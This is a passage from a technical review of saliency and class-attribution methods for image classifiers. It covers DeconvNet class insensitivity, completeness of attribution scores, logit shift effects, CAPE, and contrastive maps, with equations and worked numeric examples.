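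Grey squares are also unlike anything in normal photographs. Prediction difference analysis replaces the hidden window with plausible pixels instead. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, sample these pixels from a statistical model of the surrounding patch, average the resulting predictions, and score the window $w$ by how much the odds of the class fall:

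$$\mathrm{WE}_w(c) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

The second term uses the image without the window's original content. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the window scores 2. A pixel's final score is the average score of all the windows that contain it. Because the replacement pixels resemble their surroundings, a region that is easy to predict from its neighbours, such as the middle of a plain wing, scores low even if the network uses it.

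With windows 10 pixels wide and ten samples for each, an image 224 pixels wide needs about 460,000 predictions. These took 20 minutes for AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG on the hardware of the time.

Class sensitivity depends on which output the method measures. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the three leading classes for a picture of an elephant, all of which were kinds of elephant. The maps looked similar when they measured changes in the raw scores before the softmax, because the same features support every kind of elephant. When they measured probabilities instead, the maps differed and the ears stood out as the deciding feature.

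The table compares the cost of producing maps for $N$ classes, in addition to the forward pass that classifies the image.

| Method | How it scores a location | Extra cost | Resolution | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | Reverse filters, keeping positive signals | $N$ backward passes | Pixels | Very low in VGG-16 |
| Plain gradient | Effect of a small pixel change | $N$ backward passes | Pixels | Changes a lot, but noisy |
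| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by pixel value | $N$ backward passes | Pixels | Keeps the gradient's class differences, but zero pixels always score zero |
| LRP | Shares the logit among inputs | $N$ backward passes | Pixels | Very low under the $z^+$ rule |
| CAM | Weighted feature maps | $N$ weighted sums | Last grid, often 14 by 14 | High |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by average gradients | $N$ partial backward passes | Grid of the chosen layer | High, but can misplace evidence |
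| Occlusion | Change in output when hidden | One forward pass per position, for all classes | Size of the square | Measured directly |
| Prediction difference analysis | Change in odds with plausible replacements | Positions times samples, for all classes | About the window size | Low between similar classes before softmax, higher after |

### Why DeconvNet maps can ignore the class

The entry for DeconvNet matters most here because CLEAR uses a DeconvNet-style projection. After unpooling, Zeiler and Fergus apply a ReLU to the backward signal, which sets its negative values to zero. CLEAR's published formulas do not include this step. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet differs from computing a gradient only in how it treats ReLU layers.

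Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, trace DeconvNet's lack of class sensitivity to this step, which they call the backward ReLU. Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and let $R$ be the signal that reaches the same ReLU on the way back. The plain gradient passes $R$ on only where $y$ is positive. DeconvNet passes it on only where $R$ itself is positive:

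$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[y>0], \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

A third method, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back through a unit only if the signal and the unit's $y$ value are both positive. If two units have $y$ values of −1 and 4 and receive signals of 3 and −2, the gradient passes on 0 and −2, DeconvNet passes on 3 and 0, and guided backpropagation passes on 0 for both.

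The argument begins with guided backpropagation in a very small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. A filter fires on an image patch only if its weights point at least partly in the same direction as the patch's pixel values. When many such filters are averaged, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the average looks like the patch. The backward ReLU removes the negative class weights, and the remaining positive weights have about the same average for every class. Adding up all the patches therefore rebuilds the input image, whichever class is chosen. Without the backward ReLU, positive and negative class weights would cancel, leaving noise.

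DeconvNet doesn't check whether a filter fired, so in this small network it averages all the random filters and also produces noise. Max-pooling in effect restores this check, because the largest value in a pooling block usually comes from a position where the filter fired, and unpooling sends the signal back only to that position. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by adding a max-pooling layer to a random network, which turned DeconvNet's noise into a recognisable picture of the cat in the input. The recovery is imperfect because pooling sometimes picks a position where the filter didn't fire, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

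With a trained network, the recovery is only partial because the filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns disappear. This filtering is the same for every class, but the picture can still look like a sensible explanation because plain background fades and the animal's outline remains.

For trained networks, the argument also depends on the first fully connected layer. Nie and colleagues plotted the incoming weights of two randomly chosen neurons in this layer of VGG-16 and found very similar distributions. They infer that each neuron projects back to almost the same picture, so any class score that combines these neurons does too. This is the weakest step, because two sets of weights can have the same distribution but be arranged differently. The conclusion therefore needs experimental support, which Nie and colleagues provide.

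One test used a trained VGG-16 to compare the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet, and slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation. Another test made a slight change to a picture of a panda. The picture looked much the same, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the DeconvNet map stayed almost the same.

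An experiment with people supports the same conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps for images that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The workers were right for 53.3% of the DeconvNet maps and for only 61.2% of the maps that combined guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

The plain gradient's large distances are weak evidence that it finds the right object, because Nie and colleagues also found them in an untrained VGG-16, which has not yet learned any classes. A noisy map can change with the class without pointing to the right object. This is probably why Nie and colleagues, who measure how much the map changes, call plain gradients class-sensitive, while Gu and colleagues, who want the map to pick out the object that belongs to the class, call them non-discriminative.

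### What this means for CLEAR

If CLEAR's class maps were nearly equal, each could be written as a shared map plus a small difference, $R(x \mid c) = s(x) + \delta_c(x)$. The shared part cancels in the argmax, so $\delta_c$ alone would decide the colour, while the brightness would come almost entirely from $s$. A stroke could then appear bright in the colour of class 3, even though its brightness reflected the shape of the image rather than support for class 3.

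In Nie and colleagues' tests, the signal starts as one number, the logit, and goes back through fully connected layers that mix all locations. CLEAR's signal, however, starts as a grid with the class's own score at every cell, and its networks have no fully connected layers. If the grid for 3 is strong at the top of the digit and the grid for 5 is strong at the bottom, the projections should differ too. As a loose parallel, in Sixt and colleagues' theory of the $z^+$ rule, the collapse happens separately at each location with 1-by-1 filters, and with larger filters it is slower than in fully connected layers.

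The formulas that Kumar and colleagues give allow a closer look. They contain no backward ReLU, so the projection is linear once the pooling positions are fixed:

$$R(x \mid c) = \sum_u z_c(u)\, P_c(x,u)$$

Here $z_c(u)$ is the score of class $c$ at cell $u$ of the last grid, and $P_c(x,u)$ is the picture that the class's filter projects from that cell. In the worst case, $P_c$ is the same for all classes, but the scores $z_c(u)$ still differ. Wherever the shared picture is positive, the colour would follow the class with the strongest scores in the nearby cells, much as in a smoothed version of CAM. The colours would still carry coarse information about the classes, but the fine detail would come from the shared picture.

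The risk is greatest when two classes have similar scores in the same cells. The colour then depends on small differences between their projections, just when a reader most needs the map to distinguish the classes. Large receptive fields add to the problem because projections from different cells can overlap more. The MNIST network's small windows limit this overlap, but the dog-breed network's windows are 276 pixels wide, more than the 224 pixels of VGG's usual input, so its projections can overlap across the whole picture.

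This is inferred from the structure of the networks, not from a reported experiment. Kumar and colleagues' maps contain several colours, but small differences could also produce those. A simple check would be to print the winning class at each cell of the last grid beside the finished map. Where the two disagree, the projection has changed the winning class.

### Networks that score each patch separately

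BagNets, the patch-based classifiers described earlier, make tracing almost unnecessary. Brendel and Bethge built them from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which limits each window to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. As in CAM, the logit breaks down exactly into patch scores. Unlike in CAM, each score depends only on the pixels in its small window, so its location is also reliable.

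This reduces accuracy somewhat. With 17-pixel patches, BagNets perform about as well as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Evidence that is reliably located may also not be a sensible reason for choosing a class. Brendel and Bethge found that patches showing fingers against a greenish background were strong evidence for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. A dominant-class map would correctly colour the fingers as tench, because the network learned to use them as evidence for that class.

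### Reading classes from transformer patches

Vision transformers seem to offer the same convenience, because they keep a separate list of numbers, called a token, for every patch. Many also have an extra class token. After the last layer, the network multiplies this token by a matrix with one row per class to get the logits. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, apply the same matrix to the patch tokens, including those in earlier layers. If $h_{p,l}$ is the token of patch $p$ after layer $l$ and $e_c$ is the row for class $c$, the patch's score is

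$$s_c(p,l) = e_c \cdot h_{p,l}$$

One matrix multiplication gives scores for every class at every patch, and taking the highest-scoring class at each patch produces a dominant-class map without a backward pass. Vilas and colleagues found that patch tokens move towards the representation of a class as they pass through the layers. They also found that this depends on attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, and on context from the rest of the image. A patch can therefore score highly for "boat" because of content elsewhere in the image. When the logits come from the class token, the patch scores don't add up to them, whereas in CAM they do.

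Some patch tokens carry little information about their own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a small number of tokens with unusually large values, mostly in uninformative areas such as plain background. These tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for predicting their own position and pixels, but more useful for predicting the class of the whole image. The network appears to reuse them to store global information. In a dominant-class map, a patch of empty sky could therefore take the colour assigned to an object elsewhere in the image.

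Darcet and colleagues fix this by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can store this information instead. The unusual patch tokens then disappear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect in existing networks without retraining them. It finds the few neurons that create the large values and moves their output to an added token.

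Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, extend the patch readout from a fixed list of classes to a whole vocabulary. They convert image patches into tokens and feed them to a language model along with the question. The logit lens applies the language model's output matrix to an intermediate token and lists the words with the highest scores. Neo, Ong and colleagues used it on LLaVA in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2025). In later layers, image tokens increasingly matched words for what was in the picture. Removing the tokens at an object's location reduced the model's accuracy in identifying the object by more than 70%. This drop is better evidence that the information is local than the word matches are, since a token could match "dog" without the model ever using it.

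The words assigned to a patch also depend on the readout method. *LatentLens* (2026) compares each image token with a large collection of tokens that the language model produced while reading ordinary text, and describes the image token by its closest matches. Across ten vision-language models, this method gave meaningful descriptions for most image tokens at every layer studied, including many for which the logit lens did not. A patch may therefore hold information even when the logit lens gives no sensible word for it.

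## Making the scores of different classes comparable

A dominant-class map compares scores from separate class maps, which makes sense only if a score of 4 means as much for one class as for another. Gupta and Arora (2019) warn in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that comparing scores across labels can be "apples vs oranges" because each label may have its own scale.

CLEAR's projection can give a pixel the colour of a class with a lower score. Suppose that two feature maps hold the values 2 and 1 at some location. Class A's filter has weights of 2 and 0, and class B's has weights of 0 and 3, so A scores 4 and B scores 3. When CLEAR projects these scores back to the pixels, it multiplies each score by its class's weights again. If both feature maps project equally strongly onto a pixel, A gets 4 × 2 = 8 there and B gets 3 × 3 = 9, so the pixel takes B's colour although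 A had the higher score.

### Completeness

Completeness gives all classes the same unit. A method is complete if the evidence scores $R_i^c$ of class $c$, added over all locations $i$, equal the class's logit:

$$\sum_i R_i^c = S_c$$

A score of 4 then means 4 logit points for any class, and the softmax compares these same logits to produce the probabilities.

Gradient times input is complete in a ReLU network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The proof takes two steps. First, multiplying the input by a positive number $k$ multiplies every sum in the first layer by $k$. A ReLU preserves this factor, since $\max(0, kz) = k\max(0, z)$, and so do max-pooling and averaging. The factor therefore passes through every layer to the logit:

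$$f(kx) = k\,f(x)$$

Second, differentiate both sides with respect to $k$. The chain rule gives $\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(kx)$ on the left, and the right side becomes $f(x)$. Setting $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, and the right side is the logit. The same argument holds for every class.

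Most networks do have biases, and a single unit is enough to show what they change. With a weight of 3, a bias of −1 and an input of 2, the unit's output is 5, but gradient times input is 3 × 2 = 6. The bias accounts for the missing −1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this bookkeeping works for a whole ReLU network with biases $b$:

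$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

The second term multiplies each bias by its effect on the output. Leaving it out can reverse the order of two classes. For example, if class A's pixel scores add up to 6 and its biases contribute −3, its logit is 3. If class B's pixel scores add up to 5 and its biases contribute −1, its logit is 4, so B has the higher logit even though A has the higher pixel total. Batch normalisation, which rescales feature maps using averages collected during training, also adds constants. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

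One solution is to build the network without biases. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) report that this reduces accuracy surprisingly little. They also prove that gradient times input then equals integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated gradients normally takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations per class, while gradient times input takes one, so a ten-class map needs ten calculations instead of 200 to 3,000. But the maps of a network built without biases can't explain a different network that has already been trained with them.

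Another option is to add each bias contribution to the map at its own location. A convolutional filter adds its bias at every position, so each contribution corresponds to a place in the image. FullGrad, the heatmap that Srinivas and Fleuret build from these contributions, takes absolute values and rescales each layer's maps before adding them, so it loses completeness. A dominant-class map would need the original signed values.

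Gupta and Arora accept the error. For one randomly selected image, they plotted VGG-19's logits against the sums of the gradient-times-input scores and found a roughly straight line. If that held in general, the pixel scores would be comparable up to a common factor. However, they have no theory to explain this. Standard VGG-19 also has no batch normalisation, so the relationship may be less linear in networks that use it.

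The last layer's bias belongs to the class as a whole. Adding it to every location keeps a CAM map complete, because the map's average rises by exactly the bias, but it can also change which class dominates at a location. In the earlier example with four locations and three classes, A scores 2 and B scores 1 at the first three locations. A bias of 1.2 in B's favour would raise B to 2.2 there and make it dominant across the whole map, without any new evidence from the image.

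### Completeness fixes the total, not the places

Two complete methods can spread the same logit over different pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with two digit-classifying networks that give identical answers, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradient times input produced different maps for the two networks because it always gives zero-valued pixels a score of zero, and those pixels are the black background in the first coding but the white strokes in the second.

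A baseline makes the choice explicit, since each class's scores then add up to its logit for the image minus its logit for the baseline. This helps only if all classes share the baseline, and even then the totals can rank the classes differently from the logits. For example, if the baseline is a black image with a logit of 2 for class A and 0 for class B, A's total is 2 less than its logit for the image, while B's total equals its logit.

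Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map can in general be both complete and faithful to local sensitivity. In one of their examples, the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At the point (1.5, 1.5), the first input has three times the effect of the second. Integrated gradients gives them scores of 2.5 and 3.5, because two thirds of the path from zero runs through the region where the second input has the larger effect. At (4, 4), where the local effects are the same as at (1.5, 1.5), the scores are 10 and 6. So a complete score describes how the logit built up from the baseline, which can differ from how the logit would respond to a small change in the current input.

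Switching to another complete method may not avoid these problems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth enough models, any method that meets the common requirements of completeness, linearity and sensitivity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear model.

### Rescaling each map separately

Even complete scores stop being comparable if the plotting software rescales each class map separately. This does little harm in an ordinary heatmap, which shows one class at a time. The table applies this rescaling to the four-location example.

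| Class | Original scores | Divided by own maximum | Stretched from own minimum to own maximum | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 6 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

Dividing each class's map by its own maximum makes C tie with B at location 4, even though B's original score there is six times as high and C has the lowest logit of all the classes. Rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum makes the maps of B and C identical.

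*CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every map by the same number, such as the highest score across all classes, makes the classes comparable again but leaves the values relative. A location at 50% has half the highest score, but it didn't necessarily contribute half of the prediction.

### Shifts that leave the output unchanged

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every class's score at location 1 changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5. All three logits rise by 1.25, the probabilities stay the same, and A remains dominant. But the brightness at location 1 rises from 2 to 7, as if the evidence there were much stronger.

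In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) took a trained VGG-19, added up all the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's predictions did not change, but its Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the empty top-left corner. The map for "maze" moved to the same corner.

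A negative shift can erase evidence. Subtracting 5 from every score in the example leaves only one positive number, B's 1 at location 4. A method that ends with a ReLU, as Grad-CAM does, would then leave blank the three quarters of the map that previously showed A. Oh and Noh (2025) call this sign collapse in *Beyond Softmax*. The supplement to *CAPE* (2024) describes a similar result in a test on blood cells, even though the scores had not been shifted. CAM and Grad-CAM showed nothing for one image because every value was negative.

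Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This is a serious objection to a heatmap of one class, but a weaker one to the colours of a dominant-class map, because the argmax depends only on differences between classes, which a shift common to all classes doesn't change. However, such a shift can change the result if the method compares absolute values. Gradients of 3 and −4 have absolute values of 3 and 4, so the second class is dominant. Adding 5 to both gradients makes them 8 and 1, so the first class is dominant, although the probabilities haven't changed.

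Training with plain gradient descent is unlikely to create a large shift of this kind in the last layer, but it cannot remove one either. Softmax training changes each logit in proportion to the difference between its predicted probability and its target, and these differences add up to zero across the classes. The average of the last layer's class weights therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually close to zero. Lerma and Lucas's experiment thus shows that large shifts are possible, not that they are typical. This guarantee does not extend to earlier layers or other training algorithms.

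Subtracting the average score over all classes at each location removes the ambiguity. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5 both become 1, 0, −1. Brightness then measures how far a class's score is above the average. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts only the scores of similar classes, for the different purpose of telling a class apart from them.

Computing gradients from the probabilities also avoids the problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) explains that two equivalent models can have different logit gradients but the same probability gradients. However, using probabilities makes the scales unequal again, because the gradient of $p_c$ contains $p_c$ as a factor. A class with a probability of 0.01 has its scores multiplied by 0.01, so it will rarely dominate anywhere, even where the local evidence for it is clear.

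### Averaging probabilities gives a different prediction

Turning the scores into probabilities at each location puts them on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but the class with the highest average probability may not be the one the network predicts. In the example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 at each of the first three locations become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At location 4, B gets 0.99. Averaged over the four locations, the probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.07 for C. A therefore has the highest average, although the network predicts B with a probability of 0.62.

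The network averages the scores over all locations before applying the softmax, so B's score of 6 at location 4 adds 1.5 points to its logit. If the softmax is applied at each location first, that score becomes a probability of at most 1, and a score of 60 would give hardly any more. A's three small leads then outweigh B's large one. These local probabilities are comparable between classes, but they are not shares of the network's prediction.

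### CAPE: making the sum of the shares the prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues respond to this mismatch by changing the classifier. In CAPE, short for "CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble", the prediction is by definition the sum of the local contributions. Let $M_c(u)$ be the CAM score of class $c$ at location $u$, including the bias, and let $\bar M(u)$ be the average of these scores over all classes. The contribution of location $u$ to class $c$ is

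$$\hat P_c(u) = \frac{e^{M_c(u)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{M_{c'}(u)}} \cdot \frac{e^{\bar M(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\bar M(u')}}, \qquad \hat p_c = \sum_u \hat P_c(u)$$

The first fraction is the class's probability at that location. The second is the location's weight, which is larger where the scores are high on average, on the assumption that an object is likely to be there. The weights sum to one over the image, so the contributions of all classes at all locations also sum to one.

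| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of location | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.558 | 1.00 |
| Class A | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Class B | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.553 | 0.66 |
| Class C | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Like the ordinary classifier, CAPE predicts B here, because location 4 now has more than half of the weight. The totals are close but not equal to the ordinary probabilities of 0.29, 0.62 and 0.08.

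A dominant-class map built from these contributions has the same colours as one built from the CAM scores, because the exponential preserves the order of the classes and every class at a location gets the same weight. The brightness changes, and now shows a share of the predicted probability. A still covers three quarters of the map, but the values in its region add up to 0.29, compared with 0.55 for B's. This works only with the raw contributions. For their heatmaps, Chowdhury and colleagues rescale each class map to its own range, so the classes can no longer be compared.

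The location weights also make CAPE sensitive to shifts. If every class's score at location 1 rises by 5, that location gets 96% of the weight, and CAPE's probabilities change to 0.65 for A and 0.26 for B. The ordinary classifier's output would not change.

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a photograph of a Siberian husky. CAPE gives it a probability of 12.8% for husky and 10.9% for Alaskan malamute, and the gap of 1.9 points is exactly the sum of the differences at each location. One cell of the map adds 2.3 points to the gap and another subtracts 1.9. The five cells that add the most and the five that subtract the most together account for 1.1 points of the gap. Contributions can also be added across images, so Chowdhury and colleagues totalled those of the nucleus, the cytoplasm and the area outside the cell over a whole test set of blood-cell pictures.

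#### Two ways to train it

CAPE reuses the ordinary classifier's last layer and adds only one trainable number, a temperature that makes the probabilities sharper or softer. Without retraining, it scored 74.01% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, against 76.13% for the ordinary classifier. Averaging the local probabilities without location weights also scored 74.01%. A likely reason is the property of softmax training described above. If the average score over the classes is close to zero everywhere, the location weights are nearly equal and have almost no effect. On a collection of 200 bird species, the weights raised the score from 79.01% to 80.62%.

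Both training modes use the ordinary classifier as a teacher, with its probabilities softened:

- **Post-fitting** starts from a finished network and trains only the CAPE layer to match the teacher's probabilities. On ImageNet this took five passes through the training images.
- **Training from scratch** trains the CAPE layer alongside the ordinary one, on the correct labels as well as the teacher's probabilities. The rest of the network learns only from the ordinary layer.

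| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Overlap of the top two classes' maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with CAM | 76.13% | 84.4% |
| CAPE, post-fitted | 74.42% | 11.0% |
| CAPE, trained from scratch | 74.64% | 56.8% |

Chowdhury and colleagues measured overlap on 2,000 random validation images. They kept the locations above 20% of each map's maximum, then divided the area the two classes shared by the area that either covered. Part of the drop from 84.4% to 11.0% comes from the exponential, which shrinks the regions and makes them less likely to overlap. If a map's maximum is 6, for example, a score of 3 passes the 20% threshold, but after the exponential it is only about 5% of the maximum and fails. The much higher overlap for the version trained from scratch fits this explanation, because its outputs are far softer, with an average confidence of 6.8% on validation images, compared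 with 46.7% after post-fitting and 79.7% for the ordinary classifier.

The paper also lists an overlap of 100% for Grad-CAM, which is puzzling, since Grad-CAM and CAM should give about the same overlap on a ResNet-50. A later paper, *CASE* (2025), does support the general complaint. It compared the top 5% of locations for the two leading classes and found that Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the classes, especially on ResNet and VGG.

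#### Bringing back the shared regions

CAPE's maps concentrate on what separates the classes, such as the parts of a dog that differ between husky and malamute, and suppress what they share, such as the torso. If someone keeps only the highlighted pixels and classifies the image again, confidence can fall sharply because most of the dog is missing. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore offer a variant called μ-CAPE, where μ stands for "mutual". It skips the softmax and displays

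$$\max\big(M_c(u) + \bar M(u),\, 0\big)$$

Adding the class average brings the shared regions back. With post-fitting, the overlap on ImageNet rises to 70.3%, and the confidence lost when the classifier is given only the highlighted pixels falls from 17.5% to 12.7%, about the same as for CAM. But the values no longer add up to the prediction, and they partly reflect the scores of other classes. In the example, C's own score at location 4 is 1, but μ-CAPE shows 3.33, mostly because B scores 6 there.

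#### CAPE explains itself

After post-fitting, CAPE and the ordinary classifier chose the same class for 88.1% of ImageNet images. For the other 11.9%, a CAPE map would explain a class the ordinary classifier didn't choose. Even when they agree, their probabilities can differ widely. For the husky photograph, for example, the ordinary classifier gave 36.9% to husky and 14.7% to malamute. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that CAPE "should not be used to explain the decision process" of the ordinary classifier. Anyone who wants CAPE's maps has to use its predictions too and accept the loss of 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points in accuracy. The loss may be smaller with other networks. On the bird images, a post-fitted Swin transformer reached 87.14%, against 87.12% for its ordinary classifier.

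*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that studies of such maps report exactly which target the maps explain. For CAPE, that target is its own probability.

### Later methods that keep the average of the scores

More recent proposals leave the softmax at the end, which avoids CAPE's change to the prediction. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applies a trained classifier's last layer to every cell of the final grid and labels each cell with the highest-scoring class, producing a dominant-class map on the logit scale. As in CAM, the cell scores average to the logits, though here the scores include the biases. The classifier needs no retraining.

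Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers using boxes that people had drawn around the labelled objects. In 93.7% to 94.8% of images, at least one cell inside the box had the correct class, which is a lenient criterion. The share of all cells inside the boxes with the correct class ranged from 33.7% for ResNet-50 to 77.3% for MaxViT, a network that combines convolutions with attention. Karjauv cautions that the scores are not calibrated local labels, since training constrained only their average.

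Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, give standard networks the same ending as CLEAR's MNIST network, with a layer of 1-by-1 filters that produces one map per class, followed by averaging and the softmax. For ResNet-50, this is the same calculation as CAM in a different order, so accuracy should drop little, if at all. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 89.9% on retinal photographs and fell from 95.3% to 94.2% on chest X-rays. They also converted the several fully connected layers of VGG-16, whose accuracy on the retinal photographs rose from 90.7% to 91.5%.

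Soft-CAM can also penalise large scores during training to keep the maps sparse. One version of the penalty adds up the absolute scores of all classes at all locations, which also discourages adding the same number to every class's score. For example, changing the scores at one location from 2, 1, 0 to 7, 6, 5 raises the penalty there from 3 to 18 without improving the prediction. Training therefore favours the smaller scores, which makes the brightness of the maps less arbitrary.

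Oh and Noh keep the ordinary classifier for predictions and train a copy of its last layers only for the maps. The copy makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so adding the same amount to every class's score changes its outputs, and training can correct the shift. With CAM on a ResNet-50, the share of ImageNet images with both the right class and a sufficiently accurate box rose from 47.69% to 49.44%, but with Grad-CAM it fell from 41.14% to 40.34%. The copy fixes the zero point for each class, but Oh and Noh draw maps only for the predicted class and don't test whether the scores support an argmax across classes. Their method also shares CAPE's limitation in a milder form, since the layers that produce the map are not the ones that make the prediction.

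## Separating classes that compete for the same region

Kumar and colleagues put at most ten classes on a CLEAR map, but ImageNet, the photo collection used to train many of the networks described here, has a thousand. A dominant-class map for such a network has to leave out nearly all of them. The ones worth keeping are often similar classes that compete closely, such as two seabirds, and their class maps tend to highlight the same part of the picture. Subtracting one class map from the other can help show which features favour one class over the other.

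### Which classes to keep

Keeping a fixed number of leading classes, or adding them until their total probability passes a cut-off, can drop the class that matters most. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, discuss a photograph with a cello on the right and another stringed instrument on the left. ResNet-50 gave these probabilities:

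| Class | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Acoustic guitar | 0.081 | 0.920 |
| Banjo | 0.036 | 0.956 |
| Violin | 0.021 | 0.977 |
| Electric guitar | 0.008 | 0.985 |

Violin is the only class here that competes with cello for the instrument on the right, since the guitar and banjo classes all refer to the instrument on the left. A limit of three classes excludes violin, and so does a cut-off of 0.95. A limit of five includes it, but a picture that the network classifies with near certainty then gets four extra colours for classes with almost no probability.

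Another option is to group classes that are easy to confuse. Elisha and colleagues take their groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so sports car, cab and limousine all fall under "car". Groups based on meaning miss classes that look alike but differ in meaning. For one photograph of a screwdriver, GoogLeNet gave a probability of 0.49 to screwdriver and 0.38 to syringe, which are far apart in WordNet. *CASE* instead compares each class with the three that the network most often confuses it with on held-out images. This can include lookalikes such as the syringe, but the classes most often confused overall may not be the ones that compete in a particular image. A map that gives a whole group one colour also hides the competition between classes within the group.

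Leaving out most comparisons between classes would lose little. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed all 999 possible contrasts for a photograph of a bull-mastiff. Most of the maps highlighted the dog's face, whether the alternative was a golf ball or a minibus. Only similar classes produced more specific maps. The contrast with a boxer, for example, highlighted the snout.

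### Mean, max and weighted contrast

A contrastive map shows what supports one class more than its rivals. Let $R_t$ be the evidence score of class $t$ at some location, $z_t$ its logit and $N$ the number of classes. There are three common ways to subtract the rivals:

$$\text{mean: } R_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{s\neq t} R_s \qquad \text{max: } R_t - R_{s^*} \qquad \text{weighted: } R_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s R_s$$

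Mean contrast treats all rivals equally. Max contrast uses only $s^*$, the rival with the highest logit. Weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed, counts each rival according to its logit:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

The weight on rival $s$ is the probability that $s$ would have if class $t$ were excluded. The weights add up to one, so adding the same number to every class's score at a location does not change the result.

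In the earlier example with four locations and three classes, the logits are 1.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C. When B is the target, A has a weight of 0.777 and C has a weight of 0.223. At location 1, where the scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the weighted contrast for B is 1 − 0.777 × 2 = −0.55. At location 4, where the scores are 0, 6 and 1, it is 6 − 0.223 × 1 = 5.78.

| | Locations 1 to 3 | Location 4 |
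|---|---|---|
| B, ordinary score | 1 | 6 |
| B, mean contrast | 0 | 5.5 |
| B, max contrast | −1 | 6 |
| B, weighted contrast | −0.55 | 5.78 |
| A, ordinary score | 2 | 0 |
| A, mean contrast | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| A, max contrast | 1 | −6 |
| A, weighted contrast | 1.12 | −5.40 |

An ordinary heatmap for B would show weak support at the first three locations. Weighted contrast shows that these locations count against B because they support A more.

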